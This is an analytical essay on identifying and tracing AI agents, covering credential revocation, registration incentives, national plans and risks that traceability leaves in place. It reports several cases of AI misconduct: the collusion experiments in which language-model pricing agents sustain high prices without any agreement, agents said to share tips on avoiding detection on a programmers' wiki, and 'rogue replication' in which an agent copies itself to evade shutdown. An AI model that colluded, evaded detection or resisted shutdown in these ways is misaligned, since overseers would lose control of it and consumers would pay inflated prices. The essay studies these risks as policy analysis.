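Issuers also need a way to withdraw a credential. Suppose a thief steals the travel agent's credential at noon. The issuer can add it to a public list of withdrawn credentials, but a hotel that last fetched the list that morning will still accept it. If the hotel instead asked the issuer about every request, it would learn of the theft as soon as the issuer did, but the issuer would also learn everywhere the agent goes.

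Both problems have occurred with the certificates that websites use to prove their addresses to browsers. When an issuer did not answer a query about a certificate, browsers commonly accepted the certificate anyway, so an attacker who could block the query could defeat the check. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, shut down its query service in 2025, partly because the queries revealed which sites people were visiting.

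A third method is to use short-lived credentials and refuse to renew a stolen one. At the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a thief could take about 160 actions with a credential valid for an hour, and about 3,900 with one valid for a day.

Shorter credential lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. A million agents with hourly credentials would need 24 million renewals a day, and if the issuer's servers failed for an hour, every agent would lose its credential. Browser makers and certificate issuers nonetheless agreed in 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

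### What a missing identifier reveals

Suppose a million agents are active, and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are harmful. If 95 per cent of the harmless agents and 20 per cent of the harmful ones register, 2,000 of the 942,500 registered agents will be harmful, or about 0.2 per cent. Of the 57,500 unregistered agents, 8,000 will be harmful, or about 14 per cent.

A bank that refused unregistered agents would keep out four-fifths of all harmful agents, but it would also turn away about six harmless agents for each harmful one. Many banks would accept that. But the 8,000 unregistered harmful agents would still have no identifier for investigators to trace, and they could move to services that do not check registration.

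The bank's decision depends heavily on how many harmless agents register. If the number of harmful agents that register stays at 2,000, the results are:

| Harmless agents that register | Harmful share of registered agents | Harmful share of unregistered agents | Harmless agents refused for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 95 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 62 |
| 95% | 0.2% | 14% | 6 |
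| 99% | 0.2% | 45% | 1.2 |

The top row uses seven out of 30, the share of products in the Index that websites could recognise, as a rough stand-in for today's registration rate. At that level, a website learns almost nothing from a missing identifier, and a shop that insisted on one would lose about three-quarters of its honest agent customers. Services therefore have little reason to require identifiers until most agents have them, and until services do, few operators have a reason to obtain them.

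Smaller rewards could help break this deadlock. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites let agents with an ID skip CAPTCHAs, and that financial services limit how many requests they accept from agents without one. Operators would then benefit from registering their agents, even while unregistered agents could still use these services.

Refusing unregistered agents also gives harmful ones a reason to register. In the example with 95 per cent coverage, if half of the 8,000 unregistered harmful agents registered, the number of harmful registered agents would triple to 6,000. This would be progress if the issuer had checked who owned the agents, because investigators could then find the owners. If the owners had used stolen identities, the registrations would mislead investigators, and services might have relaxed their other checks by then.

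### Web certificates

The web's certificates show how a scheme can become nearly universal without a law requiring it. In late 2015, about 40 per cent of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over an encrypted connection, which requires a certificate. Most issuers charged for certificates, and website owners usually had to install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that opened to the public that December, issued them for free and automated the whole process. By 2020, the share of pages loaded over an encrypted connection in Firefox had passed 80 per cent.

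The spread of HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, had causes besides price and convenience. Chan and colleagues attribute it to awareness of the security benefits and to pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014, and in 2018 its Chrome browser started labelling all unencrypted pages "Not secure". Adopting encryption also protected a site's visitors immediately, whether or not other sites adopted it.

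Let's Encrypt could automate issuing certificates because it verifies only that an applicant controls a domain, not who the applicant is. Fraudsters can pass that check too. About 84 per cent of phishing sites used encryption by the end of 2020, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body.

Issuers also sold a more expensive certificate, for which they verified a company's legal identity, but it never became common. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox stopped showing the verified company name in the address bar, after Google's researchers found that users did not act more cautiously when it was missing. Nearly all websites therefore came to have a certificate for their address, but most never had one that verified who ran them.

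### Caller ID

The United States tried to make phone companies authenticate callers. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company where a call begins signs it with one of three ratings. The highest rating means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number displayed. The lowest means only that the company knows where the call entered its network. After Congress passed a law in 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to have the system running on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021. Smaller companies had more time.

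Coverage is still partial because older telephone equipment cannot carry the signatures. TransNexus, a company that sells call-screening software, found in 2024 that only about 40 per cent of the calls it measured still had a signature when they reached the recipient's phone company.

Unwanted calls can also arrive with a valid signature. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a former state party chair. Lingo Telecom had signed them with the highest rating although, according to the FCC, it had not properly checked that its customer had the right to use the number. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, and the FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

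Investigators named Lingo about two weeks after the calls. They can trace a call by asking each phone company in turn which company passed it the call, which works even if the signature is misleading. The FCC can also punish companies that do not cooperate. Phone companies must refuse calls from any company that is not on the FCC's list, and in August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from it.

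Signing agents' requests under Web Bot Auth could spread much as web certificates did. Operators can automate it at little cost, and honest operators gain easier access to websites. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, could press operators to sign requests, as browser makers pressed websites to adopt certificates.

Those signatures would not link every agent to a verified owner. Doing so is more like authenticating callers, because an issuer would have to investigate its own paying customers, mainly for the benefit of strangers. Phone companies did this only when a regulator made them, and some did it badly. The FCC also had an advantage that no agency has over AI agents, because a phone company it excludes cannot easily reach American customers another way. Near-universal signing by commercial agents therefore looks achievable within a few years, but identifying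 nearly all owners does not, at least without binding rules in many countries.

### Official plans in late 2026

Few such rules exist. The nearest is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to ensure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one. As Chan and colleagues point out, those people may still not know which system it is. The main official initiatives on agent identity do not yet oblige anyone to identify an agent:

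| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US project on agent identity | Ten principles published, demonstrations planned | Guidance only |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) group | Preparing common terms and technical designs | None unless countries adopt the resulting standards in law |
| Chinese standards on connecting agents | Published, with more than 2,000 codes issued | "Guiding" |
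| Estonian agent code | Cabinet has approved a bill, which needs parliament's consent | Voluntary even if the bill passes |
| United Nations talks | Informal meeting due on 15 December | None |

The US project belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for views on whether and how to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. Biometric Update reports that NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

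NIST published its ten principles in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that they would give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet them. The project's final product will be a practice guide, which operators will not be legally required to follow.

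Fifty-four governments back the ITU group. IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026) lists the group's planned outputs, including common definitions, ways to make credentials work across systems and benchmarks for continuously assessing agents. The group reports to the ITU's expert group on security standards, whose work items on AI agents grew from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update.

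China has gone further in practice. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes seven standards that cover identity codes, identity management, and how agents find one another and use tools. At a conference in July, officials issued codes to agents in key industries. China plans to publish the standards in English, Russian and Arabic and to cooperate with countries in South-East Asia. If other countries adopted the standards, China's codes might gain the international standing that no issuer's codes now have, but a rival American system could just as easily leave countries divided between the two.

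Estonia's plan to give AI agents official digital identities has shrunk as officials worked on it. In June, the prime minister announced that the country would be the first to create them. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) explains that people and companies could restrict an agent to, for example, viewing data or making payments up to a limit. Some newspapers took the announcement to mean that machines would get legal rights. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, replies that the aim is only to extend Estonia's existing system for delegating authority so that it covers agents acting for users.

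The version of the bill sent to ministries for comment would let only private individuals register agents, and only one each. A central database would show which agent acts for whom. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that no ministry endorsed the bill by the deadline. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, called the bill dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration achieves nothing unless agents also have authentication as strong as the national ID card. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, answered that technical work was under way in parallel and that the law would not require anyone to register.

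*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. Even if the scheme works, it will mainly cover people who want public services to know that an agent is acting for them. Harmful agents and company agents would remain outside it.

The United Nations discussions are broader and less advanced. In September, Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, under which the ITU would set technical standards and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would handle verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support, according to Biometric Update. Negotiations have not begun, and nobody has settled whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. Twenty-two leaders backed a separate call for stronger international control of advanced models, but the leaders of the United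 States and China did not.

### What full coverage would cost

Governments might eventually make identifiers compulsory. Identifiers would be useful partly because different websites could recognise the same misbehaving agent, but websites could also use this feature to track agents that had done nothing wrong.

Suppose Nadia's agent looks for a debt adviser on Monday, a fertility clinic on Tuesday and a new job on Wednesday. If it gives all three sites the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records can combine them. One hotel booking made in her name with the same identifier would then show that the records are hers. Records of delegated tasks can reveal more than a browsing history, because people often tell an agent why they want a task done and how much they can spend.

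Compulsory identification would also take anonymity away from people who need it, such as an employee who wants an agent to find out how to report an employer's crimes. It would mainly burden people who obey the rule, since a criminal could still run an unregistered agent or use someone else's identity.

South Korea's experience with human users is a warning. From 2007, its largest websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. The country's communications regulator found that the proportion of abusive comments fell only from 13.9 to 13.0 per cent. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of a popular portal and its social network. Korean websites had collected such data before the law, but the law gave them another reason to keep it. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the requirement in 2012. Identifying the owners of agents might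 achieve more, because agents can do more damage than comments, but collecting the owners' data would carry a similar risk.

Identifiers also become more attractive to thieves as more services accept them. Estonia's database would be a valuable target because it would connect agents to named people. Ansper adds that an agent with all of a person's permissions but weaker authentication than that person uses would be the easiest way into their affairs.

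If every service requires the same identifier, whoever can revoke it can shut its holder out of all of them. Someone who relies on an agent because they cannot easily use websites might lose access to their bank, doctor and tax office on the same day. A mistaken revocation would be as harmful as a justified one until someone corrected it, so the holder would need to know the reason and have a quick way to appeal.

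Private companies can hold this power, as they do with web certificates. The makers of the main browsers decide which certificate issuers their software trusts. In 2017, Google and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, because it had issued some improperly. Websites that used Symantec's certificates had to replace them. The decision was well founded, but the website owners had no vote on it. If a few companies decided which agents most websites admitted, they would have similar power over the agents' owners, some of whom might also be their competitors.

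Governments could use identity checks to exclude whole groups. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update cites this as an example of poor identity infrastructure turning a targeted order into a general shutdown. Better infrastructure would have spared American users but also made foreigners easier to exclude. A government may hesitate to give an order that affects its own citizens, and precise identification would remove that restraint.

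### Limiting the costs

One way to protect Nadia is to give her agent a different pseudonym for each website. An intermediary would keep the list linking these pseudonyms to her and disclose it only under a court order. The clinic and the debt adviser could then not match their records by identifier. But they also could not tell when the same misbehaving agent had visited both, so they would have to send their complaints to the intermediary and rely on it to link them.

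The intermediary's list would be a target for thieves. Splitting it between two organisations, so that neither alone could identify Nadia, would make theft harder but tracing slower. The protection also depends on the courts. Chan and colleagues warn that a legal investigation could give a government access to IDs. In a country where judges approve every request, pseudonyms would protect people from shops but not from the state. Even where judges are stricter, a procedure fast enough to help stop an attack in progress would leave them less time to reject improper requests.

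With selective disclosure, an agent shows each counterparty only the information that counterparty needs. Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see a user's identity. A hotel might learn whether the agent's instructions contain a jailbreak (text designed to bypass a model's safeguards) without seeing the private details in those instructions.

Someone has to decide what information each counterparty needs. If the hotel demands Nadia's name and nationality before quoting a price, her only way to refuse is to look for another hotel. A law could limit what services may ask for, as data protection law already does in Europe. But Chan and colleagues note that anyone who has obtained a user's identity might pass it on, deliberately or by accident, and cryptography cannot prevent that.

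Another option is to require identifiers only for high-stakes uses, which would avoid many of these problems. Chan and colleagues think attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in such settings, for example when a company's agent deals with critical infrastructure. Banks and power companies already know who their customers are, so they would collect little new information. They could also refuse unregistered agents without shutting out honest customers, since they could offer them another way to get in touch.

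But harmful activity can begin in places that seem unimportant. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* describes research by the Nightingale Collective, an independent group, into how OpenAI's agents used a volunteer-run wiki for German programmers. The group says that from May 2026 the agents made 15,000 edits and used the wiki as a message board to share tips on avoiding detection. OpenAI said it could not respond in substance because it had not seen the findings. Few people would have classed editing a programmers' wiki as a high-stakes use, and a rule broad enough to include it would have to cover almost every website where people can post.

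## What would remain if every action were traced

Suppose that every AI agent carries an identifier nobody can forge, and that complete, readable logs record everything it does. Investigators can name every agent's owner, and every owner is within reach of a court and can afford to pay for the damage. No country is close to this. But if it were true, the premises of coverage, tracing and accountability would hold, so anything that still went wrong would count against the reduction premise, which is that the risk consists of harms with a responsible party behind them.

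Much of the risk would shrink if every action were traced. People who used agents for scam calls would have to repay their victims, and thieves could no longer use stolen credentials to hide who they are. Hugging Face would have known within minutes whose agents had broken in. Companies would take more care with their agents if they expected to pay for every accident. The harms most likely to remain are those that occur even when every agent does what its owner authorised.

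### A chain of sales

Imagine 100 trading agents that all hold the same share. Each has an instruction to sell if the price falls too far. Agent 1 sells once the price has fallen by 0.1 per cent, agent 2 at 0.2 per cent, and so on up to agent 100 at 10 per cent. Then a piece of bad news lowers the price by 0.1 per cent. What happens next depends on how much each sale lowers the price, measured here as a percentage of the starting price:

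| Agent | Sells once the price has fallen by | Fall so far, if each sale lowers the price by 0.12% | Fall so far, if each sale lowers it by 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10%, so it sells | 0.10%, so it sells |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.22%, so it sells | 0.18%, so it keeps its shares |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.34%, so it sells | 0.18%, so it keeps its shares |
| 100 | 10.0% | 11.98%, so it sells | 0.18%, so it keeps its shares |

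If each sale lowers the price by 0.12 per cent, the drop is larger than the gap between one agent's limit and the next, so each sale triggers another until all 100 agents have sold and the price has fallen by 12.1 per cent. If each sale lowers the price by 0.08 per cent, only agent 1 sells.

The logs would show all 100 sales in order and confirm that every agent followed its instructions. An investigator could then apply the test that Zhang and colleagues use for failed tasks, and check whether changing one action would have prevented the outcome. If any single agent from 6 to 100 had kept its shares, the price would still have fallen by 11.98 per cent. But if any one of the first five had kept its shares, the chain of sales would have broken. Without agent 5, the fall would have stopped at 0.58 per cent, just short of agent 6's limit.

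Five owners are therefore to blame under this test, although their sales account for only 0.6 of the 12.1 percentage points. They differ from the other owners only in having been the most cautious about losses. Punishing them would not help much. If all five withdrew their agents, the market could absorb a shock of 0.5 per cent, but a shock of 0.6 per cent would set off the other 95 agents, and the market would fall by 12 per cent.

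Accountability would work better if it made the sales smaller. Owners who had to pay for some of the losses their sales caused others might place smaller orders. If orders were a third smaller and their effect on the price shrank in proportion, each sale would lower the price by 0.08 per cent and the chain would stop after one sale. Without knowing anyone's name, an exchange could get the same result by limiting the size of orders, or interrupt the chain by pausing trading.

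Names would be more useful before the shock, because a regulator could ask every owner for its agent's selling limit and do this calculation in advance. That would work for agents with fixed limits, but an agent that runs on a language model may have no limit to report, because whether it sells depends on what it reads that day.

The model shows only that a cascade can happen without misconduct. It leaves out buyers, who often step in when a price falls, so it can't measure how fragile a real market is.

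### High prices without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to, if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would collude this way by themselves.

In the main experiment, two competing firms each delegated pricing to a separate GPT-4 agent. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price, then received the two prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They could leave notes for themselves but could communicate with each other only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents had no information that their competitor was also a computer program.

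Each unit in this simulated market costs 1 to produce. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price in a single round, is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. The average price was about 1.69 with the instruction that included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. It was higher with the instruction that included a warning against actions that undermine profit, and the firms' combined profits then came close to a monopolist's.

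In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with a much more capable model, GPT-5.2, using the instruction that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 22 per cent above the competitive level.

The aim of avoiding a price war seems to be part of the explanation. Only 239 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and had it set prices again. The warning raised its prices by about 0.04 on average.

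If every action were traced, a competition authority could read all these notes, but it would find no messages between the firms and no instruction to collude. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices but allows a seller to watch a rival's prices and decide alone to keep its own high. The owners might also have acted in good faith. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. The authority would know why customers were paying too much, but it would have no violation to punish.

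Real sellers differ from one another more than these agents did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents that ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and impatient ones over a short period:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
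|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| One on a larger model, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened the effect, but a difference in model size did not. The smaller model followed the prices the larger one set.

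More competitors may not always help. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and average prices ended 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level. Four of the five firms held 95 per cent of the market, so their size may partly explain why they could raise prices.

Companies could also strengthen the effect without meaning to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that repeatedly improving the agents' instructions led to more stable collusion, which carried over to markets with different demand. A seller that kept whichever instructions earned the most might get the same result.

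All these results come from small simulated markets. They are good evidence that current models can sustain high prices without an agreement, but weak evidence of how often this happens in real shops, where customers can go elsewhere and new competitors can enter.

### Habits that spread through a group

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also settle on shared habits that no owner chose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a game. The software picks two agents at random from a group of 24 and shows both the same ten letters, in random order. Each agent chooses one. If the choices match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. The agents remember only their last five games and do not know that they belong to a group.

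Groups nonetheless settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when testing the agents one at a time would have found no bias. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, statistically indistinguishable from half. By their third game, they chose it about 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to settle on M.

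The choice of a letter is harmless, but the same process might produce a harmful habit. Suppose the agents of thousands of landlords and tenants come to expect one kind of reference, which recent immigrants rarely have. The logs would show how the habit spread and that no landlord asked for it. A law that covered discriminatory effects as well as intentions could still hold each landlord responsible for the result. Accountability would probably work well here, because each landlord could tell their agent to accept other references without waiting for other landlords to do the same.

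It would work less well where an agent has to match the others to do business. In the two-letter game, an agent whose first choice failed to match almost always switched letters next time. If only one owner abandoned a bad convention, that owner would mostly lose business. Universal identification has an advantage here, because a regulator that knew every owner could instruct them all to change on the same day.

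Tracing would help most if someone had planted the habit on purpose. Ashery and colleagues took groups that already agreed on one of the two letters and added agents that always chose the other, to see how many it took to convert everyone else. The share needed varied between models, from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, and was smaller when the added agents pushed the letter that the model's groups tended to favour. If one owner controlled the added agents, a trace would reveal it. But groups running on Llama 3.1 that started out agreeing on the less favoured letter switched to the other with no such agents present, so there would be no culprit to trace.

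These experiments show that collective bias can arise without individual bias, but not how readily it affects choices that matter. Each group consisted of copies of one model, paired at random, whereas real agents run on different models and deal with some partners much more than others.

### Abilities that no single agent has

A company can build an aircraft that none of its employees could build alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of AI agents may gain abilities in the same way. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely can, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents.

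In their example, four agents together produce a financial report, although none of them has all the necessary skills. One coordinates the work, another searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse them. A single strong agent could probably do all this today, but the argument requires only that some tasks remain too hard for any one agent.

A group of agents might acquire a harmful ability that none of them has alone. Reid and colleagues list collective capabilities that no principal sanctioned among their concerns. Developers mostly test models and agents one at a time, so every test could miss such an ability. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

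If someone assembled the group to cause harm, the chain of grants would lead investigators to that person. A company that combined other companies' agents for an innocent purpose could also reasonably be held responsible for the result, as a car maker is for a car built from other firms' parts. That responsibility would give the company a reason to test the combination before using it.

Tracing would achieve less if the group formed without a coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues think this might happen if agents find each other through directories and buy the skills they lack. Each owner would then have sold only an ordinary service. The logs would also come too late to prevent the first harm, because they record what a group has done rather than what it could do. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognise a patchwork AGI, and suggest tracking the hardest tasks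 that groups of agents complete.

Nobody has tested this hypothesis by experiment. The nearest real case is July's intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents divided the work among hundreds of instances. That shows agents can organise themselves on a large scale, but not that they gained an ability the underlying models lacked.

### Authorised handovers

Agents could also weaken human oversight by being very good at their jobs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever seized power or disobeyed its owner. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

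1. The economy, governments and culture serve people fairly well today. In the United States, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for people's work.
2. This is partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy. It is also because institutions need people. A government that mistreats its taxpayers, officials and soldiers risks losing their cooperation.
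3. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more tasks, organisations that hand decisions over to it will outcompete those that do not.
4. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area will spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could eventually become unable to influence what happens to them, or even to meet their basic needs, with no way to reverse the change.

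A comparison with oil-rich states supports the fourth step. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can make such governments more independent of their citizens, and expect a similar effect if most tax revenue comes from AI profits.

A bank, for example, could hand its lending decisions to an agent in stages. At first the agent recommends which loan applications to approve, and staff decide. Then it decides on small loans by itself. Later it decides on all loans, because a rival bank already works this way and answers its customers within a minute. A manager signs off on every change, and the results are good each time.

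Letting agents decide can become more common even if no other bank adopts the practice. Suppose that banks which let agents decide start with a tenth of the market, and their business grows by 20 per cent a year while everyone else's stays the same. They will have half the market after about 12 years, or after about 45 years if their business grows by only 5 per cent a year.

Full traceability would record all of this, including which manager was responsible for each handover. But none of those managers did anything wrong, and a manager who refused would mainly have lost the bank customers. Better accountability might even speed up the handovers. If a bank's staff wrongly approve three loans in every hundred and its agent only two, a regulator that fines the bank for each mistake gives it another reason to take staff out of the decision.

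#### Objections

Perhaps the most obvious objection is that earlier technologies also replaced workers, yet most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those technologies made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, so workers could move to more complex ones. They expect AI to compete with people at almost all mental work, leaving workers no such tasks to move to. The extent of that competition is still a forecast, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on it.

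Another objection is that institutions keep each other in check. For example, if AI took people's jobs, governments could tax its owners and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make citizens dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. That danger is real, but they do not show that governments would exploit that dependence. Retired people in many countries depend heavily on the state and remain influential because they vote.

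People might also notice the trend and stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because those who gain from AI would have growing power to resist, and any country that held back could fall behind others. People would also need reliable information about what was happening. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that human review of knowledge produced by AI could become obsolete.

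The argument also faces the objection that if every agent did what its owner wanted, power might pass from most people to the few who own the agents, not to the AI systems. That would be bad, but governments have dealt with overly powerful owners before, through taxes and competition law. The best reply is that competition may keep owners from using the control they still have. The bank's directors could take back its lending decisions tomorrow, but they would lose business to a rival if they did.

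Kulveit and colleagues support their case with economic reasoning and historical comparisons, not experiments. Their account of how people could lose influence is plausible, but it gives no good way to estimate how likely that loss is.

### The best defence of traceability

A defender of the remedy could accept all of this and reply that accountability does not require a culprit. Governments tax petrol without proving which car made which child ill. If the law charged agents' owners for their share of a collective harm, they would have a reason to reduce that harm even if each had behaved lawfully.

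Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a version of this idea in the market designed by Fish and colleagues, with agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. In each round, a simulated regulator reduced the profit that an agent saw:

`profit shown = profit earned − φ × X`

Here `X` is the amount the firm has overcharged so far, and `φ` is the chance of detection, which rises as average prices move from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. The agents had no information about the rule and observed only that high prices had become less profitable.

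Without regulation, prices under the profit-focused instruction ended 57 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 per cent, and the expected damages to 8 per cent. Adding a third seller that set prices at random pushed prices below the competitive level for that market. Garra ran each condition only seven times for each instruction and calls the results exploratory.

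The experiment supports the defence because it shows that a charge can change agents' behaviour when no one has agreed to anything. A real regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the rules of the simulation, and might penalise a shop whose costs had simply gone up. Legislators would also have to decide that high prices deserve a penalty even without an agreement. Identifying the owners would be easier, since most shops already trade under their own names.

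Identifiers could also show which model each seller's agent runs on and what data it receives. Keppo and colleagues discuss restricting the data that sellers exchange and encouraging them to use different kinds of algorithm. A competition authority could enforce such rules only if it knew which algorithm and data each seller was using.

Rules that bind every owner could also protect those who act responsibly. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* points out that if rigorous safety certification makes agents slower and more expensive, careful owners will lose business to careless ones. With full identification, a government could require all owners to certify their agents and remove that disadvantage, at least within its borders.

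The defence also applies to gradual disempowerment, because people can oppose a trend more effectively if they can see it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want to measure how many major business decisions AI makes and its share of the economy. They also suggest higher taxes on revenue from AI and a legal requirement for human oversight of critical decisions. Governments would need reliable records of which decisions agents had made, and full traceability would provide them.

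Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Full traceability would weaken that objection because companies could no longer break the rule secretly, but they could still lobby to repeal it or move to a country without one.

How much the defence achieves therefore varies from one danger to another, as does the evidence that the danger is real:

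| Danger | Measures that could reduce it | Would identifying owners help? | Evidence for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of sales | Smaller orders, pauses in trading | Somewhat, for checks in advance | A simple model, and past market crashes |
| High prices without an agreement | Damages for overcharging, more varied sellers | Only a little, since sellers are usually known | Experiments in simulated markets |
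| Harmful shared habits | Liability for effects, instructions to all owners | Yes | Experiments with arbitrary letters |
| Dangerous joint abilities | Tests of combined agents | Yes, if someone assembled the group | A hypothesis |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Taxes, required human decisions | Yes, for measuring and enforcing | A forecast from economics and history |

For most of these dangers, identification is of little use until someone decides on a new rule. A chain of sales may be over in minutes, so the rule has to exist beforehand. Voters would have longer to respond to the banks, about three parliamentary terms before those that let agents decide had half the market, but they would have to act while those banks and the government still needed them.

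## Using identity to slow, stop or steer a population of agents

Knowing who owns an agent does not slow it down. But a service that wants to cap what one owner's agents spend, or shut all of them out, first has to know which agents those are. This suggests an intermediate position: traceability doesn't cure the structural dynamics of agent populations, but the measures that might do so depend on it. How far they depend on it varies:

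| Measure | What it needs from identity and logs | Who would operate it | What open environments lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | An ID for the agent, linked to its owner and sub-agents | The issuer, and every service that checks credentials | A quick way to tell every service |
| Limits on rate and spending | A link from each agent to its owner, and a running total | Websites, vendors or payment companies | A total that covers many services |
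| Circuit breakers | Sometimes nothing, but logs if only some agents have to stop | Platforms, registries and identity providers together | Someone to convene them, and clear legal protection |
| Maps of influence | IDs for both sides of each interaction, and records from many platforms | A platform, a regulator or a group of companies | A place from which to observe the whole population |

### Revoking one agent or all of an owner's agents

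An issuer can shut out a single hijacked agent by revoking its credential. If a company's 1,000 shopping agents all share a flaw, revoking their credentials one by one would leave most of them shopping while staff worked through the list. The issuer could revoke all the credentials at once only if each one named the company, and it would also need a record of any sub-agents the agents had started.

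The issuer could also withdraw only some of the agents' permissions. Chan and colleagues propose certificates for separate claims about an instance, such as which tools it can access or how much autonomy it has. The issuer could cancel the certificate for making purchases and let the agents keep answering customers' questions. A mistaken revocation would then do less damage, but revoking the certificate would prevent purchases only at shops that checked for it.

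Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't stop it from running. Services that check credentials will refuse it, but only its operator, its host or the vendor of its model can switch it off. Reid and colleagues describe the danger of "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. Its owner may think the agent is gone while copies continue to act in the owner's name. Revocation would make it harder for the copies to do business, but they could still use any service that doesn't require a credential. Reid and colleagues suggest that owners cap the number of copies and their total spending in advance, so that an unnoticed population at least stays small.

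### Limits per agent and per owner

A limit works before anyone has noticed a problem, but it matters a great deal whom the limit applies to. Imagine a website that sells concert tickets and allows four per customer:

| Buyer | Tickets if the limit applies to each agent | Tickets if it applies to each owner |
|---|---|---|
| A fan with one agent | 4 | 4 |
| A reseller with 1,000 agents | 4,000 | 4 |

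A per-agent limit fails because agents are easy to copy. A reseller who reaches the limit can start another agent, but a per-owner limit would still apply because the owner is the same. Moltbook had 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners, so a limit of ten posts an hour would have allowed 15 million posts an hour if applied to each agent, and 170,000 if applied to each owner.

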